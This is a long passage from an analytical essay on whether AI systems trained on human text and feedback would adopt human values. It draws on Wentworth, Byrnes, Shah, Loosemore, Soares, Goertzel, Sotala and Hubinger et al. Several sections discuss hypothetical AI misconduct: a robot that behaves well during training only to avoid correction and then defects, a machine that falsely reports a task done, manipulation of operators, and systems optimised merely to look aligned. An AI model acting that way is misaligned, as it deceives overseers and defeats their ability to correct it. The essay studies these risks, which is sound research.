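In a later comment, Wentworth said that his 70% was the probability that the *inputs* to human values (the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people) are natural abstractions and that the general hypothesis is true. By then he would have said at least 85%. He was less sure whether values themselves are a natural abstraction. He wrote that "approximately 100%" of the people he had discussed the post with had missed this distinction.

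The post assigns the 70% to "a simple embedding of human values", and repeats this in its summary. The comment assigns it to something weaker, the concepts that values take as inputs. A model can have excellent concepts of a house, a niece and a violin without knowing who should inherit the violin. The difference affects Wentworth's overall estimate. He gave the next step, in which feedback picks out the right concept, a 10–20% chance if the simple embedding exists. Multiplying by 70% gives 7–14%, in line with his total of roughly 10%. If the 85% covers only the inputs, the calculation needs another factor for the step from inputs to values. That factor would have to be about 82% to get back to 70%, which is high for something he said he was much less confident about.

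In a reply to Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who had reviewed the post, Wentworth fell back on a weaker claim. He wrote that values need not be a natural abstraction themselves, as long as they are quick to describe for a system that already has many natural abstractions. A cake recipe, for example, is short if the cook knows what eggs and ovens are, but would be very long if written in terms of molecules. Kosoy agreed that this should reduce the number of examples needed to teach human values, though not to zero.

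How much a model's existing concepts would shorten a description of human values depends on how much of that description concerns trade-offs. A solicitor can know every person and item named in a will and still have to ask the client who gets what. Similarly, in Yudkowsky's story of the burning building, any modern model has the concepts of a mother, a fire and a window, but most of what the narrator wanted lies in how he would trade one thing off against another. A description of those trade-offs might still be fairly short, but nobody has measured its length.

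### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who works on brain-like AI, made the most useful early criticism in a comment under Wentworth's post. He accepted much of the general idea. Human brains and image-recognition networks both seem to have a concept of "tree", and neither seems to have one of "head or thumb but not any other body part". He thought this reflected the learners as well as the world, because brains and networks both look for patterns that recur and that stay close together in space and time. He also thought some concepts were more natural than others. We can form the head-or-thumb concept if we try, but it would be one of the last to occur to us.

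A prominent concept is easy to point to. If a stranger who doesn't speak your language points at one power outlet and then another, you assume she means power outlets, not places you shouldn't touch with a screwdriver. Byrnes doubted that "human values" would be this easy to point to, because the phrase covers at least two different things.

One meaning of "human values" is what an ideal philosopher would mean by the term after a "Long Reflection", a hypothetical period in which humanity thinks its values through before doing anything irreversible. Byrnes said that he could look at ten examples of this and not recognise what they had in common. The wood example suggests why a predictor would have the same trouble. The Long Reflection has not happened, so its conclusions have not affected anything a model could observe, and keeping track of them would not improve the model's predictions.

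The other is what people mean when they talk about human values. A model will certainly learn this if its training data include language, and Byrnes pointed out that this doesn't depend on a natural abstraction hypothesis. But he called the result "a horrific mess of contradictory and incoherent things". He expected that an AI maximising human values, as the average YouTube video uses the term, would produce a lot of performative virtue and in-group signalling and do little to make the world better.

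A model of human writing has to learn that Leos are supposed to be proud, because people keep writing it, even though the constellations of astrology are an accident of the Earth's position. Wentworth agreed that a concept can become natural in his sense simply because influential people use it. So the fact that a predictor has a clear concept does not show that the concept is a sound guide to action.

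Byrnes still thought developers should aim a system at abstract concepts, such as following human norms or trying to do what its programmer wants. But he thought that choosing the right concept, and noticing when it breaks down in unfamiliar situations, would take much more work, and that Wentworth's 10% was much too high. Wentworth replied that he was fairly confident about the inputs to values and much less confident about values themselves, "for exactly the same reasons you gave".

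### What a concept points to

Even the inputs to human values cause trouble, because people care about things they infer and do not directly observe. Wentworth discussed this problem in November 2020 in *The Pointers Problem*, and at the time he considered it the main conceptual barrier to alignment. For example, a woman who wants her brother to be happy would not be satisfied with a convincing smile if he were unhappy. She may also care about strangers she will never meet and whose lives she cannot affect, so nothing she does reveals that she cares.

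Wentworth imagined an AI that learns what someone wants by showing her pictures of possible worlds and asking her to rank them. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country that the news rarely covers. The pictures don't show it, so she ranks that world as high as an otherwise identical one without the genocide. When the pictures do show mass graves, usually in news broadcasts, she ranks the world low. The AI may conclude that she wants genocides to stay out of the news.

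A person's utility *u* depends on variables in her picture of the world. Her rankings show only her *estimate* of *u* given what she has seen. A system that maximises this estimate will exploit gaps in her knowledge, as in the example of the false date for the bridge.

Asking her to rank the AI's actions instead of pictures would not solve this. She can't predict all their consequences, and some may not fit her view of the world at all, just as genetic engineering would not have fitted a medieval farmer's. She may also believe in things that do not exist. If she wants the ghosts in her house to be happy, no fact about the world corresponds to her wish. An AI that adopts her view of the world will make bad predictions, and one that uses its own may find nothing in it that matches what she cares about.

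Natural abstractions would help with part of this. Wentworth thought that even an alien with a radically different worldview could notice that trees form a repeating pattern, and that examining one tells you something about the others. When a human concept matches a pattern like that, an AI can find what the person means. Text predictors also have an advantage over the AI in the example, because they learn how people picture the world as well as how it is. A language model can represent both what a believer thinks ghosts want and that ghosts don't exist, but someone still has to decide what to do for the believer.

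### Shah's intuition

Rohin Shah had made a related argument in an August 2019 interview with AI Impacts. He expected AI systems to become easier to understand as they became more powerful, because they would use features like the ones people use. A system trained on a narrow task can rely on quirks that work only for that task. He mentioned an image classifier that appeared to have a detector for "lemon tennis balls". People face a much wider range of situations, in which such quirks are useless, and more general systems would too.

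Shah's examples of useful features were agency, wanting, deception, manipulation, cause and effect, objects and three-dimensional space. An interviewer asked why a system would not skip these and find something better. Shah thought it would eventually find better features, but would learn human-like ones first. He admitted that this was "more just raw intuition and I don't really have an argument", and said he hoped to have one in a year.

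His examples are nearly all concepts for predicting what people and things will do, and they don't include "fair" or "good". They suited his purpose because he was explaining how researchers might catch a dangerous system, for instance by finding a neuron that responds when one person in a conversation is trying to deceive the other. He agreed with an interviewer that things could still go badly even if people understood a system. So his argument is relevant to whether people could inspect a model's concepts, but offers little evidence about whether one of them would be a trustworthy concept of human values.

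### Gaps in the theory

Wentworth spent the following years trying to turn the hypothesis into mathematics. By early 2023 he had the telephone theorem and several related definitions, but critics who checked the proofs found large gaps. The theorems described what happens over infinite distances or with infinitely many variables, while real abstractions have to work over finite distances and with finitely many variables. The definitions also depended on how one divides the world into variables. More than three years after the work began, nobody had run a major experimental test.

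The most serious gap for alignment by default was that the theorems did not cover how a learner *encodes* its abstractions. They described which information a good predictor should keep, but the 70% estimate was for a simple embedding, which depends on how the predictor stores that information. Wentworth accepted this criticism and the one about infinite limits. He rejected the one about variables, arguing that physical influences travel from place to place, which makes some ways of dividing up the world much more sensible than others. He had run some simple experimental checks on networks that recognise handwritten digits, but preferred to get the theory right first.

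Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a directory of alignment research, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten people work in the field full-time. Most of the relevant evidence has come from researchers with other aims.

### Do different models converge?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models' internal representations become more alike as the models improve, even when one was trained on pictures and another on text. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains the idea by treating pictures, text and brain activity as different projections of one underlying reality. The hypothesis is close to what Wentworth predicted, and comparing models trained on different kinds of data is a fairer test of his prediction than comparing two models trained on the same web pages.

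Researchers can make the comparison using about a thousand captioned pictures. For each caption, they find the ten other captions that a language model represents most similarly. They then find the ten nearest neighbours of the matching picture in a vision model, and count how many of the neighbours are the same. If the two models were unrelated, about 1% of the neighbours would match. Other measures compare the whole arrangement of pictures with that of captions.

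Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models can get higher similarity scores by chance. Models with more internal dimensions have more ways to match accidentally. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, which gives deeper models more chances to find a high score. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of vision and language models, then shuffled the captions so they no longer belonged to their pictures and repeated the comparison. They counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced.

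For a standard measure of the whole arrangement, the correlation between similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and similarity no longer rose systematically with model size. For the measure based on neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The models became more alike in which things they place close together, but not in how far apart they place them.

Researchers still disagree about how much models' representations converge. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", while *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that models' agreement about which examples are nearest neighbours collapses on larger sets of examples. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) attributes at least part of that collapse to comparing a fixed number of neighbours. The ten nearest captions are the closest 1% of a thousand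 but the closest 0.001% of a million, so the models have to agree about much finer differences. The same paper shows that the correction by Gröger and colleagues can itself remove a trend in the overall arrangement of examples, so global convergence remains an open question. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects instead to the inference that models with similar representations are all discovering a single reality.

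These comparisons use photographs, captions and video clips. They support at least a weaker form of the claim about trees and cars, that models agree about which things resemble each other. If values followed the same pattern, different models would agree that fraud resembles theft but might not agree on how much worse one is than the other. A goal requires agreement on the second point too, because acting on values means making trade-offs.

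### Tests that involve values

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 look for moral concepts inside language models. *BACH-V* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on abstract descriptions of ten values. In six open models, the probes then detected the same values in stories about concrete events and in the models' reasoning about decisions. Strengthening or weakening a value's representation also changed the models' decisions about concrete cases. This is good evidence that models have simple embeddings of individual values. But as with the moral direction in BERT, researchers had to choose the values and supply examples before they could find the embeddings.

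Other studies use moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models learn during pretraining to separate these concerns much as people do when they label text. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) found a distinct direction for each concern in one family of models, OLMo. The directions overlapped somewhat, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.22 to 0.26, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Psychologists usually divide the concerns into those about protecting individuals and those about holding groups together. The directions did not follow this division, because care, in the first category, paired with sanctity, in the second.

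How well a model's concepts match people's seems to depend on how they are tested. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 language models on a task that psychologists had given to people, listing whatever comes to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. The researchers sorted the answers into four kinds, such as physical experience, emotion and word association, and checked whether models and people used each kind for the same words. The best model's answers correlated with people's at 0.38, whereas two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. Models gave more word associations than people did and mentioned feelings less often. Larger models did no better, and the models resembled each other much more than they resembled people.

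A second experiment in the same study comes close to testing the step from concepts like trees to concepts like values, because it included both concrete and abstract words. The models' correlations with people ranged from 0.36 to 0.53 for concrete words and from 0.18 to 0.37 for abstract ones. When the researchers named 14 qualities, including morality, and asked how strongly each word related to them, the best model reached 0.76, against a human ceiling of about 0.87. The models had learned a good deal about how people see these words but did not use it in the same way unprompted. On 213 emotion words, *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) found that models trained to follow instructions matched people better than other models. In Chlapanis and colleagues' listing task, by contrast, models with only pretraining came moderately closer to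 people.

Models can also agree with each other about morality without agreeing with the people whose language they use. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) examined how the moral language in a dilemma affected models' judgments. In English, Russian and Chinese, words about care and fairness made models more likely to call an action permissible, while words about loyalty, authority and sanctity made them less likely to. These patterns only partly matched native speakers' values, and the match varied by language.

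Some of these studies test values as well as objects, but all of them use models that learned from human writing. Any similarity in the models' value concepts could come from that shared source, so it doesn't show that a predictor trained without it would form the same concepts. To test whether values are a natural abstraction, researchers would need a model that learned to predict people without reading any moral language, perhaps from video of their daily lives. They could then check whether it had formed the same value concepts as a language model. None of the studies above did this.

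## Would a machine that understands what people want also do it?

A model can have a good concept of what people value and still act on something else. In 2014 Loosemore, then at Wells College, argued that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would not do this. He was criticising scenarios in which a machine with well-meaning instructions does something monstrous. The psychologist Gary Marcus had written in the New Yorker that a machine programmed to maximise human pleasure might put everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. A MIRI document suggested that such a machine might rewire people to be happiest sitting quietly in jars. Yudkowsky imagined a superintelligence that took its goal from a network trained to recognise smiling faces and filled the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

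Loosemore found these machines incoherent because they are supposedly too clever for anyone to stop, yet believe that kindness might mean doing something violent to people against their will. If a person proposed rewiring everyone's brain, most of us would question their sanity.

### The argument from simpler requests

Loosemore's *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* (2015) adds a step missing from the 2014 paper. If the machine ignores everything it knows about happiness when it plans the dopamine drip, it has probably ignored what it knew on other occasions too. It would have spent its "entire childhood pulling the same kind of stunt", and so could never have become superintelligent.

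Sotala turned this into a worked example. A programmer asks a machine to put a red block on a green one, turn off the lights and write a sonnet, and it does all three. The programmer asks whether "a spring day" would work as well as "a summer's day" in the first line, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. When asked what is going on, it says that the programmer is testing its intelligence. Each request takes more knowledge of what the programmer has in mind. A machine that then chose dopamine drips would be ignoring a huge amount of that knowledge, and would have failed the earlier tests.

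Loosemore preferred to reverse the example, in an exchange that Goertzel reproduced in his IEET essay. The machine is asked to stack the blocks and writes a sonnet instead. When the programmer objects, it replies that it fully understands that sonnets have nothing to do with stacking blocks, but its planning module judged the sonnet optimal. Nobody would think such a machine was becoming superintelligent.

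The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A machine able to overpower people must first have become good at a great many ordinary tasks.
2. To do ordinary tasks that people set in ordinary language, it must work out what they mean and act on it.
3. It handles "make people happy" with the same machinery as "put the red block on the green block".
4. So a machine that acted against the obvious meaning of the large request would have done the same with small ones, and would never have become dangerous.

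The first two premises are plausible, though people later disagreed about how much GPT-4's grasp of ordinary requests proved. But a machine with a wrong goal could carry out the small requests as well as one with the right goal. A machine will put the red block on the green one if it wants to do what the programmer means, but also if it wants the programmer to mark the test as passed or wants to avoid being switched off. Writing a sonnet instead would serve none of these goals, so the tests can rule out an incoherent machine but not a coherent one that wants something else. Sotala's machine also knows that it is being tested, which is what a machine would need to know to behave well only during tests.

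### Machines that cannot doubt themselves

Loosemore thought people believed the stories because they had one kind of design in mind, which he called Canonical Logical AI. A machine of this kind stores its knowledge and goals as statements made of symbols with clear meanings, and a planner picks whatever scores best against the goals. He accused his opponents of adding a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", under which the machine, once it reaches a conclusion, cannot consider evidence that its reasoning went wrong.

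A superintelligence would know that many of its concepts have vague boundaries, that its probabilities contain errors, and that it sometimes stops a search early for lack of time. Loosemore thought no intelligent system could know all this and still treat its conclusions as beyond question. He expected such a system to notice the contradiction and redesign itself.

Loosemore favoured "swarm relaxation", in which many simple elements adjust to one another until they satisfy a large number of weak constraints. Behaviour then depends on so much context that no single badly written goal can ruin everything. Neural networks are closer to this than to the logical design, and a language model contains no sentence that states its goal. He was right that the future of AI did not lie with the logical design, but training can still spread a bad habit across a network's millions of connections as easily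 as a good one.

### Knowing without caring

*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a reply posted under the 2015 essay, argues that it isn't. The machine in Yudkowsky's stories listens to the protests, revises its beliefs, and learns that its programmers now regard its goal as a mistake. The usual slogan is that the genie knows but doesn't care. The machine carries on because its actions follow from the goal, and the goal doesn't refer to what the programmers want.

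Another reader of Loosemore put this more formally. Suppose programmers try to define benevolence and write down a rule, B001, when they want B002. A clever machine can work out the difference, but if it was built to maximise B001, nothing in its design would make it switch to B002. The Oxford philosopher Bostrom had already stated the general principle, known as the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

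In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) compared the machine to people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable only for the sake of reproduction. They do not conclude that contraceptives are abhorrent, because understanding the process that made them does not make them want to serve it.

The comparison with evolution shows that understanding an intention need not create a motive to act on it, but it is weaker evidence of how often a trained model would lack that motive. Natural selection shaped human desires long before anyone understood it, whereas a model has already read a great deal about what people want by the time raters train it. Training could therefore make use of that knowledge, which evolution could not do.

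Soares also explained how the smiley-face machine could go wrong without misunderstanding anything. Suppose its goal is to have as many human-shaped, happy-looking objects as possible. Nearly all such objects so far have been people about two metres tall, whose lives matter. But the goal doesn't specify size or moral worth, so a machine that maximizes the count will make the objects small and easy to make. It may know that they aren't people. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard, whose proposal had prompted the example, first objected much as Loosemore did, that a machine able to control the galaxy could surely tell a smiley face from a human one. In 2012 he acknowledged the flaw in his proposal.

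### Why not tell it to do what we mean?

If the machine will understand people, its makers could perhaps give it the goal of doing what they mean and let it work out the details later. But they would have to install that goal before the machine is clever enough to help them define it. Soares thought this design was worth pursuing and described how it might work. The machine would label part of its model of the world as "the operator", extract her preferences from that part, and use them to rate possible outcomes.

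He then gave an example in which the operator asks the machine to take a friend of hers into hiding. The machine could do so, or it could abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, spend the savings on improving the operator's life, and report that the friend is safe. If she trusts the report, a machine that learned her preferences from her observations alone would abandon the friend, much as Wentworth's AI would keep genocides out of the news instead of preventing them.

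The machine might also change the operator so that her preferences are easier to satisfy. Forbidding it to influence her would not work, because even asking her what she meant influences her a little.

Loosemore had considered a version of this worry, Yudkowsky's example of a machine that is supposed to satisfy its programmers and rewires their brains so that they are satisfied. Loosemore asked why a machine required to check its plans would rewire anyone before checking whether the rewiring was acceptable. This is a good answer if the machine follows a rule that it must ask before every action. It does not help if the machine is raising a score for satisfaction, because rewiring the programmers raises the score. Feedback training uses scores, so developers who want the machine to follow the rule have to find a way to teach the rule through scores.

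A machine's existing goals can also interfere with learning new ones. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong 2015) points out that when a machine learns values rather than facts, the values it already has are at stake and affect how willing it is to learn more. It may try to manipulate the teaching. *Learning values versus learning knowledge* gives the example of a machine learning what people mean by "chocolate bar". If it only needs to know the meaning, it benefits from getting the concept right. If its goal is to make chocolate bars, and it has to learn the definition as it goes, it has a reason to prefer a definition that makes them easy to produce. So evidence that prediction gives models accurate concepts doesn't show that the concepts will stay accurate once they become goals.

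In reply to his critics, Loosemore accepted that certain kinds of planner would produce the behaviour in the stories. He wasn't worried, because he thought a machine with such a planner would go wrong throughout its development and never learn enough about the world to outsmart humanity. His argument applies to a machine that writes sonnets instead of stacking blocks, but not to one whose goal happens to agree with its makers' wishes on everything they have asked it to do so far.

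One participant in the same discussion thought the two sides meant different things by a goal. Yudkowsky's side had in mind an instruction to make people happy, accompanied by a vast file specifying exactly what happiness is, so that any error in the file would be part of the goal. Loosemore's side meant a brief instruction whose details the machine would investigate or ask about. Each side's conclusion follows fairly well from its own idea of a goal.

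### Bringing up a machine

Goertzel admitted he did not fully follow Loosemore's reasoning but thought he understood the intuition. In his own version, the Value Learning Thesis, a machine brought up with human values will very likely come to hold them. The thesis applies only under certain conditions, which the table compares with the two stages of training a language model.

| Goertzel's condition | Pretraining on text | Feedback training |
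|---|---|---|
| The machine's intelligence rises from below human level to human level over the period | Partly: ability grows a great deal | Partly: the model already has much of its ability |
| Its teachers maintain some variety of human values, consistently and thoroughly | No: the text contains every variety, including thieves' | Partly: raters can be consistent, but so can their mistakes |
| It learns these values in its own dealings with people, in varied real situations | No: it reads about other people's dealings | Partly: people judge its answers, often in artificial tasks |
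| It has little computing power beyond what its teachers' requests require | Unclear | Unclear |

The argument depends mostly on the last condition. Yudkowsky had used the complexity of human values to argue that machines were unlikely to end up with them. In his IEET essay, Goertzel used the same complexity to argue the opposite. He reasoned that if values form an intricate web, faking them convincingly takes a lot of work, so having them is easier for a machine with no computing power to spare. He cited mirror neurons, brain cells that he thought let people simulate others with the same machinery they use to be themselves. This saves effort, and it works best when the two people share values.

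A text predictor weakens Goertzel's argument because it has to predict what liars write as well as what honest people write. Before it is trained to be helpful, it has read many examples of deception and flattery, and can probably imitate both. It already has most of the abilities it would need to fake human values. Goertzel also compared only two possibilities, having human values and faking them. A model that gives the false date for the bridge is doing neither, since it has no hidden values to conceal and no lies to keep consistent.

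Goertzel accepted that the thesis might hold for some designs and not others. He set aside worries about machines trained purely by reinforcement learning because he thought they would be too inefficient to learn complex human values. Developers later avoided much of that inefficiency by pretraining models on text before applying reinforcement learning, which made those worries relevant again.

The thesis covers machines only up to human-level intelligence. For more intelligent machines, Goertzel proposed a separate thesis that if a machine with human values improved itself carefully, it would end up with values similar to those people would have if they improved themselves in the same way. In *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems* (2021), he still described both theses as "far from definitively proven", though he thought them more solid than Bostrom's.

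### Sotala's middle position

Sotala agreed with Loosemore that a machine with such a literal mind would have failed early, and that nobody could simply program a sentence such as "maximise human happiness" into an AI. But he thought the stories were still useful for newcomers who think one simple moral rule would be enough.

He thought his opponents, including his earlier self, had treated two claims as one. The Indifference Thesis holds that a machine can do harm without malice, merely by not caring about something people care about, much as builders pave over ants' nests. The Difficulty Thesis holds that making machines care in the right way is so hard that people may fail even if they take strong precautions. The stories support the first thesis but not the second, because they describe machines that nobody would have trusted.

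Sotala now defended only a weak version of the Difficulty Thesis, which holds that human values are harder to "correctly learn and internalize" than most other concepts, and that this might lead an otherwise intelligent machine to act against them. He had given up the strong version largely because learning algorithms were picking up complicated concepts as a by-product of simple tasks. His example was a program that only had to judge whether English sentences were valid. This was perceptive for 2015, and it describes the hope behind pretraining quite well. But although it makes *learning* values look easier, it has little bearing on whether a machine would *internalise* them.

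He gave several reasons why internalising human values might go wrong. A machine might become intelligent so quickly that it escaped control before its teachers had finished, like a toddler who becomes a genius but keeps a toddler's morals. Or values might have many "degrees of freedom", so that a machine could agree with people in every case its teachers had tried but disagree in new ones.

People might extend their values to new cases in similar ways because they share something that examples of behaviour don't convey. It could be emotional empathy, or something we take so much for granted that nobody would think to build it into a machine. It could also be shared needs. A commenter on Goertzel's essay suggested that people would come to value cows' lives more quickly if they didn't enjoy eating meat. A machine that never eats wouldn't have that reason to hold back, and might soon value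 cows as highly as humans. Some people would think the machine was right, which makes it harder to say what counts as a mistake.

Sotala also raised the possibility that people hold some values only because others enforce them. But a machine should not treat every value as an end in itself. Ideas about who owned the air above a field had to change when aeroplanes arrived, and copyright has changed with publishing technology. A machine that never revised such rules would be a nuisance, but if it treated every rule as only a means to an end, it might drop some that people wanted it to keep.

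He had once thought humanity would probably fail even if its brightest minds did their utmost, but by the end he thought cautious, talented people would probably solve the problem. A later essay, *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, offers another reason for hope. If the aim is a machine that follows instructions safely, rather than one that takes charge of the future, its other motives can be somewhat odd as long as it rejects opportunities to go rogue, such as by deceiving its owner.

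### Is there a separate place for the goal?

The slogan about the genie depends on a machine's knowledge being separate from its goal. Shah doubted this. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that the clearest arguments for AI risk all involve a powerful general intelligence that can take any goal and is given the wrong one. The systems of the time were different. Training had given them rules of thumb that tended to go with high reward, and they followed these rules without working out what would bring the most reward.

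Shah did expect more advanced systems to plan. His example was a search for a program that plays noughts and crosses. At first the search finds programs with rules such as taking the centre square or blocking two in a row. Eventually it may find one that plays out every possible continuation and cannot lose. He put the chance of something similar at about 70%, if present techniques led to human-level AI within two decades. But he thought such a planner's aims would be a "mishmash" that nobody could neatly separate from its intelligence. He expected it to resemble people, who change their goals fairly often when someone persuades them.

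The optimists' best answer to the slogan is that a model may have no separate place for its goal. Its concept of what a user wants may then guide its actions directly, and feedback may only need to strengthen a connection that already exists. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, changing how strongly a model represented a value also changed its decisions, which gives this some support. A survey by Snoswell and colleagues suggests the connection can still be weak, since it finds that models understand morality much better than they practise it.

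Shah said his doubt made him less confident in the existing arguments for danger but did not give him an argument for safety. He agreed with an interviewer's objection that a person with enormous power could be dangerous without maximising anything. His comparison with people also works against the optimists. Human intelligence and motives are thoroughly mixed, yet people who understand natural selection still use contraceptives, so a mind can know something without being motivated by it even when its intelligence and motives are not separate.

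### Learning the objective as a goal or as a fact

Two months before Shah's interview, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) examined what might happen if a trained system did plan towards a goal of its own. The paper calls whatever the training rewards the "base objective". The system's own goal can differ from it even if the system is not deceptive. Suppose an agent is rewarded for reaching the door in a maze, and every door in training is red. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors, it may go to the objects. Reaching doors and reaching red things earned the same reward in training, so training could not favour one goal over the other. Sotala's degrees of freedom raise the same difficulty for human values.

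With enough varied training, the system will probably have to represent the base objective somewhere. It may internalise the objective, which means that training reshapes its goal. Or it may only *model* the objective, as one more fact about the world. Hubinger and colleagues described three ways this could end:

- Training adjusts the system's goal until it matches the base objective.
- The system's goal comes to point to its model of the base objective, so that it pursues whatever the model describes.
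- The system keeps a different goal, and serves the base objective only to avoid being changed.

The second outcome is closest to what the optimists hoped for. By reading, the model learns a concept of what people want, and feedback makes that concept its goal. In the third outcome, the model is like the genie, except that it behaves perfectly until training ends.

A toy example shows why a machine with a different goal might behave well during training. A robot's makers reward it for going to corner A of a small grid, but its goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. It makes five trips, and its makers can change its goal only after each of the first two. If it goes to B straight away, they change its goal and it never goes back, so it reaches B once. If it goes to A twice, they leave its goal alone and it can go to B on the remaining three trips. More generally, with *m* trips after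 training, the robot can reach B *m* times if it waits until training ends, but only once if it goes there straight away.

The robot will be patient only if it has a goal that extends beyond the next correction, knows roughly what the training rewards, and expects the threat of correction to end. A robot that cared only about the current trip would go to B at once, and its makers would correct it. A language model can easily learn what the training rewards, since people have written a good deal about how developers train such models. It is much less clear that a model fresh from pretraining has a lasting goal to protect, because predicting the next word does not obviously give it one. Feedback might therefore give it a good goal before it develops a bad one.

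Hubinger and colleagues partly agreed with Goertzel that pretending takes extra resources. A deceptive system has to spend computing time looking for a chance to stop pretending, so training that rewards speed should favour sincere systems, though on a difficult task the extra time might be trivial. Training that rewards compactness could instead favour deceptive systems. A system that has internalised the whole objective must store a full description of it, while a deceptive one needs to store only where the details can be found in its environment. But a sincere system can save the same space if its goal points to its model of the objective, so compactness alone doesn't determine whether a system will do what people want or only understand it.

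Hubinger and colleagues also suggested that a system might learn to model the objective faster than training could change its goal. Pretraining on text is an extreme case, since the model learns about human values before any rater has judged its answers. They called their analysis speculative, and it leaves open whether a system that understands the objective would also pursue it.

Even a system that fully internalised the base objective might not give people what they want. In feedback training, that objective is a high score from the reward model. Such a system would give the false date for the bridge, and would have no reason to hide anything. Hubinger and colleagues treated the gap between the base objective and the programmers' intentions as a separate problem, which they called outer alignment.

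### What each side needs

Loosemore's argument depends on a strong version of his third premise, namely that whatever makes a machine act on what people mean in small tasks will also work in large ones, and in cases where nobody can check the result. Goertzel's argument holds only if pretence takes more resources than a machine has, and seeking approval takes more than being honest. Their critics' argument requires training to produce a goal that matches people's wishes wherever developers look but differs from them somewhere important. For a machine to wait for its chance to act on that goal, the goal must also survive training.

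Stacking blocks can't test this, because the right goal and the likely wrong ones lead to the same move. A better test rewards two goals equally in training, then puts the machine in a situation where they lead to different actions, as in the blue doors example. Researchers could ask a language model how a careful historian would answer the question about the bridge, then check whether it gives a hurried rater the same answer.

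If Goertzel is right that spare computing power makes it practical for models to fake their values, models with plenty of it should do so more often than similar models with little. To test Shah's view, researchers could alter a model's internal representation of what a user wants. If this changes the model's predictions about the user but not how it treats the user, the knowledge and the motive are more separate than Shah supposed.

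The patient robot, which behaves well only to avoid correction, is harder to test for. Researchers can give a system good reason to think that training is over and watch whether its behaviour changes. If it behaves worse, that would be strong evidence that it is this kind of robot. Continued good behaviour would be much weaker evidence that it isn't, because, as Soares observed, a system that knows its operators are watching and would disapprove of its preferences may pass every test they set.

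## Could a little imperfect feedback be enough?

Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* describes how feedback might turn a model's knowledge of human values into its goal. Suppose pretraining has left the model with a simple embedding of those values, and developers then train it on labels that record what people say they want, as a proxy for what they value. The model could predict these labels fairly well by using its existing concept of human values as a proxy for them, without learning anything about the people who did the labelling.

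For this to work, the labels have to be good enough that human values predict them better than the model's other concepts do, but too noisy for the model to work out how people produced them. A model that did work this out would score better by predicting the raters, and would give a hurried rater the false date for the bridge. Wentworth described this range of label quality as a window that training has to hit, and warned that it might not exist.

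He expected most training objectives to miss real values, because even a little data would show how the proxy differed from them. He hoped developers would try many objectives and keep the systems that seemed to do what people wanted. But this again selects systems by how they appear. He thought the most likely failure was a system optimised to look as if it was working, with or without any intent to deceive.

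This step's 10–20% chance of success is the main reason Wentworth's overall figure was only about 10%. He roughly halved that figure for the long term, because an aligned system would have to help align its successors, and nobody could be sure that it was aligned in the first place.

### A toy version of the window

A small calculation, which is not Wentworth's and uses invented numbers, shows what the window depends on. Suppose a learner is deciding whether the labels follow *what is good* or *what raters approve of*. The two hypotheses differ on a share *d* of cases. The labels in fact follow approval, apart from random errors at a rate *e*. Given the concepts the learner already has, the approval hypothesis takes *k* more bits to describe, so the learner starts with odds of 2^*k* to 1 against it.

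Only the cases where the hypotheses differ can tell them apart. In such a case the label sides with approval with probability 1 − *e*, which multiplies the odds in favour of approval by (1 − *e*)/*e*. Otherwise it divides them by the same amount. The average gain, in bits, is (1 − 2*e*) log₂((1 − *e*)/*e*). Since only a share *d* of the labels are informative, the approval hypothesis overtakes its rival after about this many labels:

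*n* ≈ *k* / (*d* (1 − 2*e*) log₂((1 − *e*)/*e*))

The window also has a lower limit, because there must first be enough labels to rule out cruder concepts. Suppose one is "sounds polite", which is 10 bits simpler than "what is good" and differs from it on 30% of cases. The same formula gives roughly how many labels this takes. With *k* = 20 and *d* = 0.02, the window is as follows.

| Random errors | Labels before "what is good" beats "sounds polite" | Labels before "what raters approve of" beats "what is good" |
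|---|---|---|
| 20% | about 28 | about 830 |
| 30% | about 68 | about 2,000 |
| 40% | about 285 | about 8,500 |

The middle row matches the bridge example, where raters chose the false date seven times out of ten.

Noise slows both steps by the same factor, so the upper edge is always about thirty times the lower one. A developer with noisier labels can use more of them before the model learns to predict the raters, but also needs more of them for the model to learn values, so adding noise does not help in this model. Someone who collects 100,000 labels is past the upper edge in all three rows. A smaller *d*, which means labels that are right more often, would widen the window. If better-informed raters approved of the wrong thing in 0.2% of cases instead of 2%, the upper edge would be ten times higher.

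The calculation leaves out several things, most of which make the window narrower. For example, instead of learning a complete theory of raters, the learner could keep its theory of goodness and add a small exception, such as preferring an exact date to an honest expression of doubt. An exception like that takes few bits to describe, so the model could learn a common mistake long before a rare one.

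The figure of 20 bits is also a guess. Human writing describes flattery, advertising, job interviews and lazy examiners at great length. For a model trained on it, the concept of what impresses a hurried reader may be as easy to use as the concept of what is good, and if *k* is zero or less, there is no window.

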